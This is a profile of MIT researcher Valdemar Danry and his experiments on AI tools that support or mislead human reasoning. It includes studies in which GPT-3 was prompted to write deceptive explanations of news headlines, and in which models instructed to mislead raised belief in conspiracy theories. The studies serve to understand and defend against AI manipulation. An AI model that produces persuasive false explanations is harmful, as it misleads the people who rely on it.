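# Valdemar Danry: career and research on AI and human reasoning

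## Who is Valdemar Danry, and how did he come to study AI and reasoning at MIT?

Valdemar Danry is a researcher and artist at the MIT Media Lab, where engineers, designers and artists work together on new technology. He studies how artificial intelligence (AI) changes the way people reason. He also builds systems that he hopes will help people reason better, instead of only giving them answers, which researchers in the field call reasoning augmentation. He is doing his doctorate in Fluid Interfaces, Pattie Maes's research group, where the Media Lab's page *Valdemar Danry* listed him as a graduate student in September 2026.

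Danry's main experiments examine how people decide whether to believe a claim after an AI system comments on it. He has tested whether a question from the AI helps more than an explanation, whether people are more likely to believe an AI's incorrect assessment when it gives reasons, and how a month of conversations with a chatbot affects people's ability to spot misinformation.

### Training and degrees

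*Valdemar Danry*, a short biography from the Zagreb arts organisation Kontejner, gives his background as philosophy of mind, neuroscience, extended reality and AI. Philosophers of mind ask what thoughts and experiences are and how they depend on the body. Extended reality, or XR, covers virtual reality and technologies that add computer-made images or sounds to the real world. The biographies from MIT and the hosts of his talks list no undergraduate degree or university and don't describe how he joined Fluid Interfaces.

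His first paper with the group, *Wearable Reasoner* (Danry, 2020), presented a prototype of a wearable AI assistant meant to counter the errors that personal bias and outside misinformation cause in human judgement. According to MIT Media Lab, the paper won a Best Paper award at Augmented Humans, a conference on technology that extends human abilities.

Danry earned a Master of Science in Media Arts and Sciences in June 2023, with Maes as his adviser. For his thesis, *AI Enhanced Reasoning*, he developed AI systems that check the logic of an argument and help people find its flaws. He also examined how easily people fall for deceptive explanations, in which an AI gives reasons for calling a true statement false or a false statement true. Finally, he tried out AI-framed questioning, in which the AI turns its explanation into a question that the user must answer. He concluded that intelligently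 designed AI systems can support human reasoning, but warned of the risks of relying on them too much.

Danry has continued to study both how AI can help people reason and how it can mislead them. MIT Media Lab's *Valdemar Danry* page lists the questioning experiment at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, in 2023, and the experiment on deceptive explanations at the same conference in 2025. *Human-AI Interaction for Augmented Reasoning* describes a workshop on using AI to improve reflective and critical thinking, which Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues including Zana Buçinca, Chenhao Tan and Thad Starner organised at CHI 2025. He had two papers at CHI 2026: the month-long misinformation study, which Anku Rani led, and a workshop paper with Maes on whether AI systems could train people's intuitions as well as prompt them to stop and think.

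### Fluid Interfaces and Advancing Humans with AI

Fluid Interfaces works at the intersection of human-computer interaction and AI. DLD's *Pattie Maes*, a conference biography, lists health, wellbeing and learning as the group's main applications. Another biography, also titled *Pattie Maes*, says Maes is particularly interested in cognitive enhancement through immersive and wearable systems that help people with memory, attention, learning, decision-making and communication. Human Operator, a recent project on the group's page at MIT Media Lab, lets an AI briefly control the user's body to help the user learn a physical skill. Another project addresses misinformation that people hear, which they cannot pause over as they could a headline.

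The Forbes writer Stephen Ibaraki interviewed Maes, Danry and two other students about the group. According to MIT News, he said its work included sensors, machine learning, brain-computer interfaces, psychology and neuroscience. A student there can fit in while running experiments on logic one year and building a device for the eye the next.

Advancing Humans with AI, or AHA, is a wider research programme at the Media Lab. Maes directs it with Pat Pataranutaporn, Danry's most frequent collaborator apart from Maes. In a March interview, Thriving on Overload's *Pat Pataranutaporn on human flourishing with AI* (2025), Pataranutaporn said the programme would launch on 10 April 2025 with a public symposium on whether people can design AI for human flourishing. Its researchers study how AI can strengthen human reasoning and how it can "quietly replace it", in the words of MIT Media Lab, and they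 measure the downsides of relying on AI assistants. The programme's selected work on critical thinking includes two of Danry's papers, the 2020 one on the wearable assistant and the 2023 one on questioning.

The interviewer, Ross Dawson, said that in some other fields, people who think better with an AI fall back to their old level once they lose it, and asked Pataranutaporn whether anyone at MIT had checked for this. Pataranutaporn answered that they had not yet, but that it was on the programme's list. The 2026 study by Rani, Danry and their colleagues examined the question in the context of misinformation.

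### The people he works with

Maes is Danry's adviser and a co-author of most of his papers. In Thriving on Overload, Pataranutaporn describes her as one of the pioneers of software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf.

Pataranutaporn was a graduate student in Fluid Interfaces alongside Danry and is now an assistant professor at MIT. He founded and directs the Cyborg Psychology group there, which studies how AI can both improve and diminish learning, decision-making and critical thinking, according to MIT Technology Review's *Pat Pataranutaporn*. He and Danry have worked together on the wearable assistant, AI-framed questioning and deceptive explanations. They also wrote a 2021 paper with Maes, *Machinoia, Machine of Multiple Me*, about integrating with past, future and alternative versions of oneself.

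Yaoli Mao of Columbia University joined the wearable project, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Wearable Reasoner* page, and co-authored the paper on the questioning experiment three years later. Matthew Groh and Ziv Epstein joined for the work on deceptive explanations. They presented an early version with Danry, Pataranutaporn and Maes at a 2022 conference on computational social science, and co-authored the full 2025 paper with Danry.

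MIT also names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Reality Labs and Microsoft Research among the organisations he has worked with, but gives no details of the projects.

### Characters, bodies and exhibitions

Much of Danry's published work from 2021 to 2024 is on subjects other than arguments, including AI-generated characters, which are synthetic faces, voices or whole personalities, sometimes modelled on real people. In 2021 he and Pataranutaporn, with Joanne Leong and others, published a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on using such characters for personalised learning and well-being. In the 2022 paper *AI-Generated Characters: Putting Deepfakes to Good Use*, Danry, Leong, Pataranutaporn and seven co-authors made a similar case for deepfakes, the realistic imitations of real people that most readers know from fraud and political trickery.

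Leong, Danry and Pataranutaporn then shared first authorship of a 2022 study of virtual instructors who resemble people the learner likes or admires. Pataranutaporn said in Thriving on Overload that learners taught by a virtual Elon Musk, at a time when many of them saw Musk as a hero, reported more motivation than learners with a generic AI teacher and were keener to go on to advanced material. The paper's title mentions only motivation and positive emotions, which are different from learning more. Leong led a 2024 follow-up in which AI tailored the contexts of new vocabulary to each learner, and its main result also concerned motivation. In the 2023 paper *Living Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Danry and others proposed AI-generated characters as mementos.

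Misha Sra worked on the deepfakes paper, the virtual instructors and the mementos. She earned her doctorate in Fluid Interfaces under Maes in 2018 and now directs a laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, according to Laval Virtual. Her other project with Danry, *Situated VR* (Sra, Danry and Maes, 2022), looked at what happens when people take off a virtual reality headset. Some users find that parts of the virtual experience linger and disturb their daily life. The three researchers called these effects experiential artifacts and asked 76 users about them in an informal online survey. Such a survey can establish that the artifacts occur and roughly what they are like, but hardly how common they are. To make the return to reality less jarring, the researchers proposed virtual scenes that blend with the user's real surroundings.

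Danry's other recurring subject is the body. His 2022 paper *On Eliciting a Sense of Self when Integrating with Computers* examines what it takes for a person joined to a machine to experience the combination as "me", a problem from his philosophical background. According to MIT Media Lab's *Eliciting a Sense of Self when Integrating with Computers*, he worked on the project with Pataranutaporn, Sang-won Leigh and Florian Mueller of Monash University. He also worked with Maes and C. Morris on EmbER (2022), a system that shares one person's internal bodily sensations with another to improve social perception. In 2023 the same three published a study of how changes in a wearable device's feedback affect the wearer's feeling of controlling and owning it. In 2024 Danry, Maes and three others presented a wearable device that stimulates the retina electrically to produce artificial visual sensations,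 which the team used to extend the wearer's awareness of the surrounding space.

Danry has shown work at the BOZAR Centre for Fine Arts in Brussels, at Ars Electronica, an Austrian institution for art and technology, at Electrical Artifacts and at the MIT Museum. The organisation Kontejner describes him as interested in how an augmented body shapes experience of the world, where the body is both a physical object and something a person lives through. In his talk for Kontejner's *AI / XR Organs*, he spoke about reshaping the senses and cognition with XR and AI. Among other things, he asked how people can use these technologies to improve their thinking without relying on them too much, a concern he also raises in his master's thesis.

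### His aim for AI

On 5 March 2026, Danry gave an online talk, "AI & The Future of Critical Thinking", in the AHA programme's seminar series. The abstract, in MIT Media Lab's *AHA Seminar Series* (2026), warns that AI systems which answer people's questions and shape their choices could leave them "passive, dependent, and less able to reason for ourselves". Danry hopes the same technology can do the reverse, and the accompanying biography says he researches ways AI can "amplify rather than erode human reasoning". He gave a talk with the same title and message to public officials, company leaders and educators, in the series that hosted Nordic AI Summit's *AI & The Future of Critical Thinking*.

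*AI Co-Reasoners*, an older MIT Media Lab project page, explains the reasoning behind this aim. Researchers have mostly tried to make AI systems more accurate, less biased and better at explaining their outputs. But when a person makes an important decision with an AI's help, what matters is how well the two perform together and whether the person keeps control. A more accurate AI need not lead to better decisions, because its users may stop checking and accept its remaining mistakes, or distrust it and reject good advice. Danry therefore experiments on people and judges an AI system by what its users come to believe.

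### Some terms, and an argument about video games

An example from Pataranutaporn's interview in Thriving on Overload helps explain a few terms that recur throughout this work. Someone claims that video games make people violent, and offers as evidence that one gamer slapped another last week.

An argument is **logically valid** if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The argument in the example is invalid because the slap could have happened even if video games don't make people violent. The two gamers may have quarrelled over money, for instance. Adding the premise that games will eventually make every gamer do whatever one gamer does would make the argument valid, but nobody should accept that premise. Philosophers call an argument sound only if it is valid and its premises are true. The conclusion of an invalid argument may still be true. Even if research showed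 that some games do make players violent, last week's slap would not have proved it. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry's team applied the same test to an AI's verdicts, asking whether each verdict would follow if the explanation for it were true.

**Discernment** is the ability to tell true statements from false ones, or sound arguments from unsound ones. Suspicion alone isn't enough, because a listener who dismisses every claim about video games will reject this bad argument but also the good ones. To measure discernment, an experimenter therefore has to show people both kinds.

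If the listener asks a chatbot and it wrongly replies that the slap is strong evidence, accepting that answer is **overreliance**, which means following an AI system's output even when it is wrong. If the chatbot had correctly called the argument weak, the same listener might have agreed just as thoughtlessly, and nobody would have noticed. An experiment on overreliance therefore needs to include some wrong answers from the AI, because overreliance is visible only when the AI makes a mistake.

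**Reflection** is the slow, effortful checking of a judgement. In *Augmenting Intuition*, Danry and Maes (2026) contrast it with intuition, a fast judgement that comes before any deliberate checking, often with a feeling of confidence or conflict. For example, a vivid story about a gamer slapping someone can make it feel right at once to conclude that every gamer will turn violent. Another listener may feel that something is off, and this unease can lead them to reflect on whether one violent gamer supports that conclusion. Reflection can also shape intuition, since a person who has worked through one such argument may sense the flaw in the next one sooner. But reflection takes attention away from whatever the person was doing, and Danry and Maes point out that people reflect only now and then, for instance when a first judgement feels uncertain or a lot is at stake.

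## Can an AI system help people judge arguments better?

People reflect only now and then, so Danry has mostly built tools that intervene when someone hears or reads an argument. The first spoke to its wearer through glasses. Later ones ask questions on a screen, vibrate on the wrist or check the logic of an essay. In experiments, some of these tools improved people's judgements during use. It is less clear whether the users reasoned better or just followed the tool.

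### Wearable Reasoner

Wearable Reasoner, the 2020 prototype, tells its wearer whether a claim they have just heard came with evidence. Nick Bild describes the steps in *Trust Me, I'm an AI*. The wearer connects Bose Frames, commercial glasses with a microphone and small speakers, to a phone. The phone detects speech and converts it to text. One online service restores the punctuation, and another runs a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to label the claim as supported or unsupported. The wearer hears the result through the glasses.

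Danry's team used a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on labelled claims and evidence from 58 divisive topics, and its average accuracy was 90.5%. In the basic mode, the wearer hears only whether the claim had support. In the explainable mode, they also hear a sample of the evidence, if there was any.

Wearable Reasoner checks only whether a claim comes with evidence. It does not check whether the evidence is true or whether the conclusion follows from it. If someone says that video games make people violent and cites a slap last week, the device could well label the claim as supported, even though the argument is invalid.

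The researchers presented people with arguments on divisive issues and compared the two modes. Participants rated how much they agreed with each claim, how reasonable they found it and how willing they would be to donate to an organisation that backed it. According to MIT Media Lab, people who heard explanations agreed more with claims with evidence than with claims without it, and found them more reasonable. The lab's account omits any result on willingness to donate, the number of participants and the size of the differences.

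A wearer who simply trusted the device would have given much the same ratings, but in interviews participants said they weighed the feedback against their own judgement and were happy to have a second opinion. The team expected explanations to prevent overreliance, but Danry's later experiments on deceptive explanations gave reason to doubt this. Bild saw "Orwellian overtones" in an ever-present voice that tells people what to believe, and warned that biased or manipulated training data could distort its advice.

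### Asking instead of telling

In the CHI 2023 experiment, Danry's team had the AI ask questions. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, reproduces an example from the study. The statement in the example is that government action cannot achieve equality of opportunity, and the evidence offered is that Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was eventually repealed.

In an ordinary explanation, the AI would tell the user that the argument is invalid because the failure of one bill doesn't show that every other government measure would fail. AI-framed questioning uses the same information but leaves the user to draw the conclusion. The AI asks whether one British bill's failure to bring equality of opportunity means that other government actions can't bring it either. A user who answers "no" has found the flaw, but may never check whether the bill was repealed, because the question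 concerns only the logic.

In *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested the method with 204 participants, who judged whether statements on socially divisive issues were logically valid. The researchers compared AI-framed questions, causal explanations (which give the reason for the AI's verdict) and no feedback. Participants were significantly better at recognising flawed statements with the questions than with either alternative. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, which gives the number of participants as 210, adds that the questions made people keener to check other sources before making up their minds.

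Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!* gives figures for only one statement, which said that violent video games cause aggression, because one player had stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. Half the participants accepted this as logical, while 70% noticed the hasty generalisation when the AI put it to them as a question. These figures are second-hand, and Business Digest doesn't say whether the half who accepted the statement had read an explanation or received no feedback, so they give only a rough idea of the gain.

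The AI in the experiment was always correct, so anyone who read its explanations could have got every answer right by agreeing with them. The question about the Equality Bill strongly suggests the answer "no", but an explanation reveals even more. If questions still worked better than explanations, people were probably doing more than copying the AI. Perhaps they read explanations without changing their minds, whereas questions made them work through the argument.

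The reported gain is in identifying flawed statements. Discernment also requires recognizing sound ones, so the gain could partly reflect greater suspicion of all statements. The experiment can't show whether people keep any of the skill after weeks of use, or once the AI stops asking questions.

The study also doesn't show what happens when the AI is mistaken. An AI that mistook a valid argument for a flawed one could ask an equally pointed question and lead the user to abandon a sound belief. This affects how far the result applies to everyday chatbots. Melissa Heikkilä, in *A chatbot that asks questions could help you spot when it makes no sense*, presented questioning as a possible remedy for chatbots that state falsehoods as facts. But a chatbot that fails to detect its own mistake may not ask the question that would expose it. Microsoft recommends the technique to reduce overreliance,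 but warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with their users.

### Augmented reasoning as a research field

By 2025 Danry was trying to bring together other researchers who build such tools. The CHI workshop he organised that April drew three times as many sign-ups as expected. In *Human-AI Interaction for Augmented Reasoning*, the paper that set out the workshop's programme, Danry and colleagues list the techniques that had made these systems possible, including argument mining, which finds claims and evidence in text, fact-checking, crowdsourcing, cues that direct attention, and large language models. A system can use them to point out a flaw, suggest a counter-argument or supply evidence.

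On the workshop's website, Danry and colleagues say that such systems should help people make better-informed decisions which they feel they "arrived at through their own thinking processes". This is a risky standard to design for, because a skilful manipulator also leaves people feeling that they made up their own minds. The feeling alone can't show that a system has improved anyone's reasoning. The organisers also want design principles that put users' agency, autonomy and long-term learning first, and systems that build good intuitions as well as encourage reflection.

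They also name several unsolved problems. People may come to rely too much on a reasoning assistant without meaning to. An assistant may need a model of how its user thinks to give useful feedback, and someone could misuse that model, for instance to find the arguments the user is worst at resisting. Researchers also lack good ways to measure whether critical thinking has improved. Elena and Anastasia Sergeeva gave a talk at the workshop on the gap between what experiments measure and the "nebulous concept" of critical thinking. The psychologist Thomas Costello gave the first keynote, on the promise and peril of AI persuasion.

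### A fact-checker on the wrist

Chitralekha Gupta and Suranga Nanayakkara presented a wearable fact-checker at the same workshop. A year later, with Danry, Maes and two others, they published a study of FactNudger, a similar device that runs on a smartwatch and a phone. FactNudger transcribes a conversation, picks out claims and searches the web for evidence. It then waits for more speech, ignores the claim, or makes the watch vibrate and show a short explanation while the phone lists the sources. FactNudger checks whether a claim is true, whereas Wearable Reasoner only reported whether the speaker had given evidence.

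Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling the Facts*, tested the idea on 34 university staff and students. They used a staged version of the watch and timed its alerts in advance to control its accuracy, planting errors so that it was right 87.5% of the time. Each participant watched two compilations of eight short video clips, one with the watch and one without. The clips made true and false claims about everyday topics such as health and animals, but not politics.

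Participants rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 7, before and after watching. Average belief in the false claims fell from 3.61 to 2.38 with the watch and rose by 0.31, to 3.92, without it. Belief in true claims afterwards was about the same with and without the watch, so the watch hadn't made people more suspicious of claims in general.

Participants also made about twice as many checks when they wore the watch, an average of 10.5 against 5.3. But the researchers counted glances at the watch as checks, along with pauses, rewinds and web searches, and participants could only glance at the watch when they were wearing it. The higher count is therefore weak evidence that people investigated more for themselves.

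Of the planted errors, wrongly flagging true claims did more damage than missing false ones. Belief in true claims rose by about 1.5 points when the watch left them alone, but fell by about one point when it flagged them. Belief in the falsehoods it missed hardly changed. MIT Media Lab's *Feeling-the-Facts* (2026) concludes that people relied too much on the device when it flagged a claim, and mostly fell back on their own instincts when it didn't.

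People therefore followed the watch whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that much of its benefit came from trust in its verdicts. That may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a chocolate bar contains nuts, but it falls short of reasoning augmentation. The benefit also depends on the device's accuracy. On 125 real claims, the working version of FactNudger gave the right verdict 77% of the time, well below the accuracy of the staged version. It chose the right response in 40 of 50 difficult conversational cases, such as jokes and unfinished sentences, and took about 3.5 seconds to respond after someone stopped speaking. The team plans to test it next in real conversations.

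### Checking the logic of an essay

Critical Inker, a writing tool from 2026, combines the logic-checking and questioning that Danry had studied separately in his master's thesis. Hugenroth, Danry and Maes (2026) describe it as a plain text editor that gives no feedback while the user types, because early interruptions can get in the way of composing. The user asks for an analysis when the draft is ready.

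A large language model first maps the essay's claims and the reasons for them. It separates reasons that support a claim on their own from reasons that work only in combination. For example, "the shop is closed on Sundays" and "today is Sunday" together show that the shop is closed today, but neither does alone. The model then takes each link in turn, assumes the evidence is true and works out whether the claim follows. The researchers split up the work because the model did worse when it had to map and judge the argument at once.

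The user then sees the results in one of two ways. Visual feedback marks the flaws in red and explains them. The Socratic chatbot, named after Socrates's habit of teaching through questions, takes one flaw at a time and asks how a particular reason supports a particular claim. It is instructed not to give the answer away. The chatbot adds a comment to the text as a reminder to fix the problem only after the user has put it into words.

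Hugenroth and colleagues checked the analysis against material that people had already labelled. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they chose, the links between claims and reasons overlapped 91.2% with those in a sample of 100 essays, and the verdicts on validity were right for 87% of 100 short sentence pairs. GPT-4.1 scored 93% on validity, but its response times varied more. These models are far more capable than the classifier in Wearable Reasoner, and newer ones may well do better. Even so, about one in eight of Claude's validity verdicts was wrong, and the sentence pairs are simpler than the arguments in real essays, where writers leave many premises unstated. If the checker finds a flaw that isn't there, the chatbot will question the writer about a sound argument.

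Something like this may have happened in the pilot, in which three people tried the visual feedback and four tried the chatbot. One chatbot user complained about being asked a question that the essay answered in its next sentences, but also said the discussion had encouraged them to develop the point. Another said the tool "let me think for myself instead of just writing it for me". Users of the visual feedback liked its clarity, but one found it quite complex. Comments from seven people can help the designers improve the tool but aren't enough to show which version makes people reason better.

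### Tests by other groups

Other researchers have built similar assistants. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) presents a browser tool that highlights doubtful passages in online discussions, explains possible fallacies, and suggests web searches and questions that challenge the text. Most newer tests come from education.

*Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) summarises two encouraging studies. Wang compared an assistant that only asked questions with ordinary feedback from teachers and classmates. Students writing in a second language improved more with the assistant at using evidence and dealing with counterarguments, though not at taking a position. The questions came from a fixed list, so the benefit didn't depend on an AI tailoring them to each essay. Namaziandost and Teng found larger gains in critical thinking and argumentation with a Socratic assistant than with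 a generic chatbot or no AI. The comparison with the generic chatbot suggests that the style of conversation matters as well as access to AI.

Favero and colleagues ran their own classroom study in the same way. Their chatbot, MAIKE, looks for weaknesses in a student's essay, drafts eight questions about them and picks one to start with. It helps the student examine the issue in Think mode and plan a change in Write mode, but it never supplies wording for the essay. The researchers assigned 65 secondary-school students to MAIKE or to an ordinary educational chatbot with the same language model and interface.

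About 40% of the students improved their essay scores. The MAIKE users differed in how they worked, spending more of their conversation on ideas (56% against 44%) and moving back and forth between discussing and editing. Students who carried ideas from the conversation into their revisions also tended to gain more. The most capable or motivated students may have been the most likely to do this, so the link doesn't prove that the conversations caused the gains, and the researchers treat the comparisons as exploratory. But the link fits an earlier finding they cite, from the logs of more than 14,000 students, that about half made no revisions after AI feedback.

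Questions may be less useful to experts. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, added them to a system that helps clinicians choose treatments for chronic low back pain. One question was whether it mattered that a patient was 47, close to a threshold at 50, and another was how confident the clinician was in the decision. The six spine specialists who tried the prototype generally thought the questions wouldn't help them much, because they already considered those factors or thought them unimportant. They thought the questions would be more useful for novices, or as reminders at the end of a long day.

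Fischer and colleagues concluded from the interviews that a good question fits the situation, comes at the right time and isn't too demanding. It should also raise something the person wouldn't otherwise have considered, and the person should be able to answer it and act on it. A fixed set of questions is unlikely to do all this, so the team has begun to generate questions with a language model. A few of the generated questions were about details missing from the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels, and the researchers warn that these could mislead a clinician.

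## Are people misled more when an AI explains its wrong answers?

In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people complied more readily with a request that came with a reason, even a trivial one. A language model can write a fluent reason for either of two opposing verdicts, and that reason may not describe how the model reached its answer. Many designers, however, assume that explanations make an AI system safer to rely on, because users can read the reasons for a verdict and reject it if they are bad. Danry's team had hoped for this from Wearable Reasoner.

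In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that an AI's wrong verdicts about news headlines misled people more when they came with a reason. The reason added about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, much less than the effect of the wrong verdict itself. A submission error left Maes, an equal contributor, off the author list, and citations should include her, according to a note in the published version.

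### The experiment

The researchers recruited Americans online. Their 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, gives the number of people analyzed as 1,192, but the two groups it describes add up to 1,199. In one group, 589 people judged news headlines, and in the other, 610 judged trivia. The 2025 paper focuses on the headlines.

Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned participants to receive either the AI's verdicts alone or its verdicts with reasons. Everyone judged 20 statements and received feedback that was right about half the time, without knowing when it was wrong. The researchers call feedback deceptive whenever it supports the wrong verdict, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Deceptive feedback that gives no reason is called a deceptive classification.

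One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" on 2 April. A participant first rated it on a slider from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Suppose they chose 2, for "probably false". The AI then replied in one of four ways:

- An honest classification said only that the headline was false.
- An honest explanation added that the organisation had said nothing about such an event.
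- A deceptive classification said only that the headline was true.
- A deceptive explanation added that Planned Parenthood had announced a national bus tour for its "Abortion Without Apology" campaign, with a stop in Raleigh.

The slider stayed at 2 unless the participant moved it. They also rated how much they knew about the topic. After all 20 statements, they answered six questions about their trust in the AI and three from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist the first answer that comes to mind.

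The bus tour sounds like something a fact-checker would find, but it doesn't show that anyone announced an Abort-a-Palooza. The researchers therefore classed this explanation as logically invalid.

GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote the explanations. The researchers showed it examples from professional fact-checks and had it complete the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because". It produced five honest and five deceptive candidates for each of 40 headlines. The researchers ranked these automatically, favouring text that stayed close to the headline and repeated few words. They then checked the highest-ranked ones for truth and logic, which left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

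Someone running a disinformation campaign might well select material in a similar way, but a person asking a chatbot a question gets whatever the model writes first. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what selected explanations can do than of how strongly an ordinary chatbot error misleads people.

### How much the reasons added

Danry and colleagues report that deceptive classifications raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72, and that deceptive explanations increased these effects by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. The figures for true headlines are easy to misread because the regression's baseline is a false headline with an honest classification.

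Participants rated such headlines 1.68 on average. The 0.71 is the rise from that baseline when the classification was deceptive. The −1.72 is an interaction term, which gives the difference between the effect of deception on true headlines and its effect on false ones. The effect on true headlines is the sum of the two, 0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01. A deceptive classification thus lowered belief in a true headline by about one point compared with an honest one. The 0.32 and the −0.72 are interaction terms too. Adding up every term that applies to each case gives these average ratings:

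| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest classification | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive classification | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Adding a reason to a wrong verdict therefore moved belief by 0.25 points in the wrong direction on both kinds of headline. Participants still found true headlines slightly more believable than false ones after deceptive classifications, but they found the false ones more believable after deceptive explanations. Adding a reason to a correct verdict moved belief in the right direction by only 0.07 points on false headlines and 0.15 on true ones.

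With trivia, explanations made no significant difference. Deceptive classifications alone raised belief in false statements by 1.19 points and, once the terms are added up, lowered belief in true ones by 1.38. The researchers suggest in the preprint that people have less at stake in trivia and so accept a verdict without needing a reason. The main finding applies to news headlines, most of them about American politics, and may not extend to other kinds of question.

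### Who was misled, and by which explanations

People who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test are usually better at spotting false news. In this experiment, participants' scores on the test made no significant difference to the effect of deceptive feedback. The researchers suggest that people may defer to a system presented as a fact-checker instead of thinking for themselves. The test also had only three questions, so it is a coarse measure of how much someone tends to reflect.

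Participants who trusted the AI more were more affected by its deceptive classifications, and this didn't change significantly when the AI explained its answers. But participants answered the questions about trust at the end, so some may have reported more trust because they had already accepted what the AI told them.

People who rated their own knowledge highly believed false headlines slightly less than others did when the AI gave a wrong answer without a reason, but they lost most of that advantage when it explained the answer. For each standard deviation of extra self-rated knowledge, belief in false headlines was 0.16 points lower after a deceptive classification, but only 0.05 points lower after a deceptive explanation. People who felt knowledgeable still didn't believe false headlines more than others did. *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), an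 MIT Media Lab summary for general readers, makes the stronger claim that people confident in their own knowledge were sometimes more influenced by misleading reasoning. The paper suggests overconfidence as a cause. But participants rated their knowledge after reading the AI's feedback, so a detailed explanation may itself have made them feel well informed.

The researchers draw their most practical lesson from logical validity. On false headlines, the effect of deceptive feedback was 0.35 points smaller when the explanation was invalid, while on true headlines validity made no significant difference. In one sentence of the preprint, they wrote that invalid explanations had increased belief in false headlines, which contradicts their own negative figure. The 2025 version corrects this. An additional analysis in the preprint supports the finding on false headlines. The team had GPT-4 estimate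 how strongly the public would think each explanation supported its verdict, and higher estimates were associated with more belief in false headlines. Estimates of how true the explanation sounded made no significant difference.

Danry and colleagues conclude from this that teaching people to notice invalid arguments could protect them. The evidence is thin, as only 11 of the 28 headlines were false. According to the preprint's list, four of these had valid deceptive explanations and seven had invalid ones. The headlines also differed in how believable they were. One of the seven with invalid explanations claimed that Dick Cheney, the former US vice-president, had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay, which many people would doubt whatever reason the AI gave.

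The researchers write that they analyzed only the 6,000 ratings made after an explanation, but the regression table lists 11,780, the total for both groups. If the table is right, about half the ratings came from people who never saw the explanations whose logic was being studied. The experiment also included no training in logic, so it can't show whether such training would help.

### From "just as convincing" to "more often"

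The team's claim about deceptive and honest explanations grew stronger over three years. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues began with a smaller experiment, reported in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest* (2022), in which 128 people judged 14 headlines with explanations labelled as coming from either an AI or a human fact-checker. The label made no significant difference to accuracy or trust. Deceptive explanations lowered accuracy and honest ones raised it, so the researchers concluded that people were just as likely to believe either.

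The larger experiment followed. In *AI systems that generate deceptive explanations can amplify beliefs in false information*, the summary that accompanied its data in 2023, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues said only that deceptive explanations "can be more persuasive" than deceptive classifications. By 2024, in the title of the preprint, deceptive AI systems with explanations were "more convincing" than honest ones. In the 2025 title, deceptive explanations instead change people's beliefs "more often" than honest explanations do.

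Both later titles are based on a comparison that the researchers had not preregistered (publicly committed to before collecting the data). They measured how far each rating moved after an explanation, regardless of direction. On false headlines, ratings moved an average of 0.39 points after an honest explanation and 0.68 after a deceptive one. On true headlines, the averages were 0.54 and 0.94. These figures measure how much ratings changed, so they don't support the words "more often".

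They also don't show that the deceptive reasons were more persuasive. A participant who rates a false headline 2 can move down by only one point when the AI correctly calls it false, but up by three when the AI calls it true. Honest feedback will often confirm what someone already suspects, leaving them little to revise. Comparing honest and deceptive classifications given without reasons would help show whether the reasons mattered.

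The 2022 results partly fit this explanation. Before any feedback, participants scored 62.7% for accuracy on false headlines. Honest explanations raised that score by about 17 percentage points, and deceptive ones lowered it by about 37. On true headlines, participants started near the middle, at 53.1%. Honest explanations raised that score by 31 points and deceptive ones lowered it by 11, so deception did not consistently have the larger effect in that experiment.

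The comparison between deceptive explanations and deceptive classifications is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned who saw the explanations and planned the analysis in advance.

### Experiments with newer models

GPT-3 is far less capable than the models people use now. Danry's team argue that newer models could write more persuasive deceptive explanations, because users can get around developers' safeguards.

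In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had frontier models argue for or against conspiracy theories. Models instructed to mislead increased people's belief in the theories. On average, neither side had an advantage, but arguments against the conspiracies were more likely to produce very large changes of mind. They also had about three times as much effect on what participants were willing to post on social media. These results are closer to the 2022 title's "just as convincing" than to the later titles, although a conversation about a conspiracy theory gives an AI much more room to argue than a short comment on a headline.

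In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people judge factual claims and matters of opinion before and after reading an AI's response. The researchers varied the response's tone and the number of facts, statistics and citations. More detail made people more likely to switch sides, and moved their beliefs about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale. A neutral tone shifted beliefs most, by an average of 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for an emphatic tone and 10.6 for a hesitant one.

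The deceptive explanation about the bus tour had much the same style, with specific details and no hedging or insistence. But the AI was always right in Wu and colleagues' factual task, so their results can't show how much more persuasive specific details make a false claim. In 19.3% of all cases, participants moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood it. Danry's comparison of deceptive and honest explanations used a measure that ignores direction, which would count these cases as persuasion.

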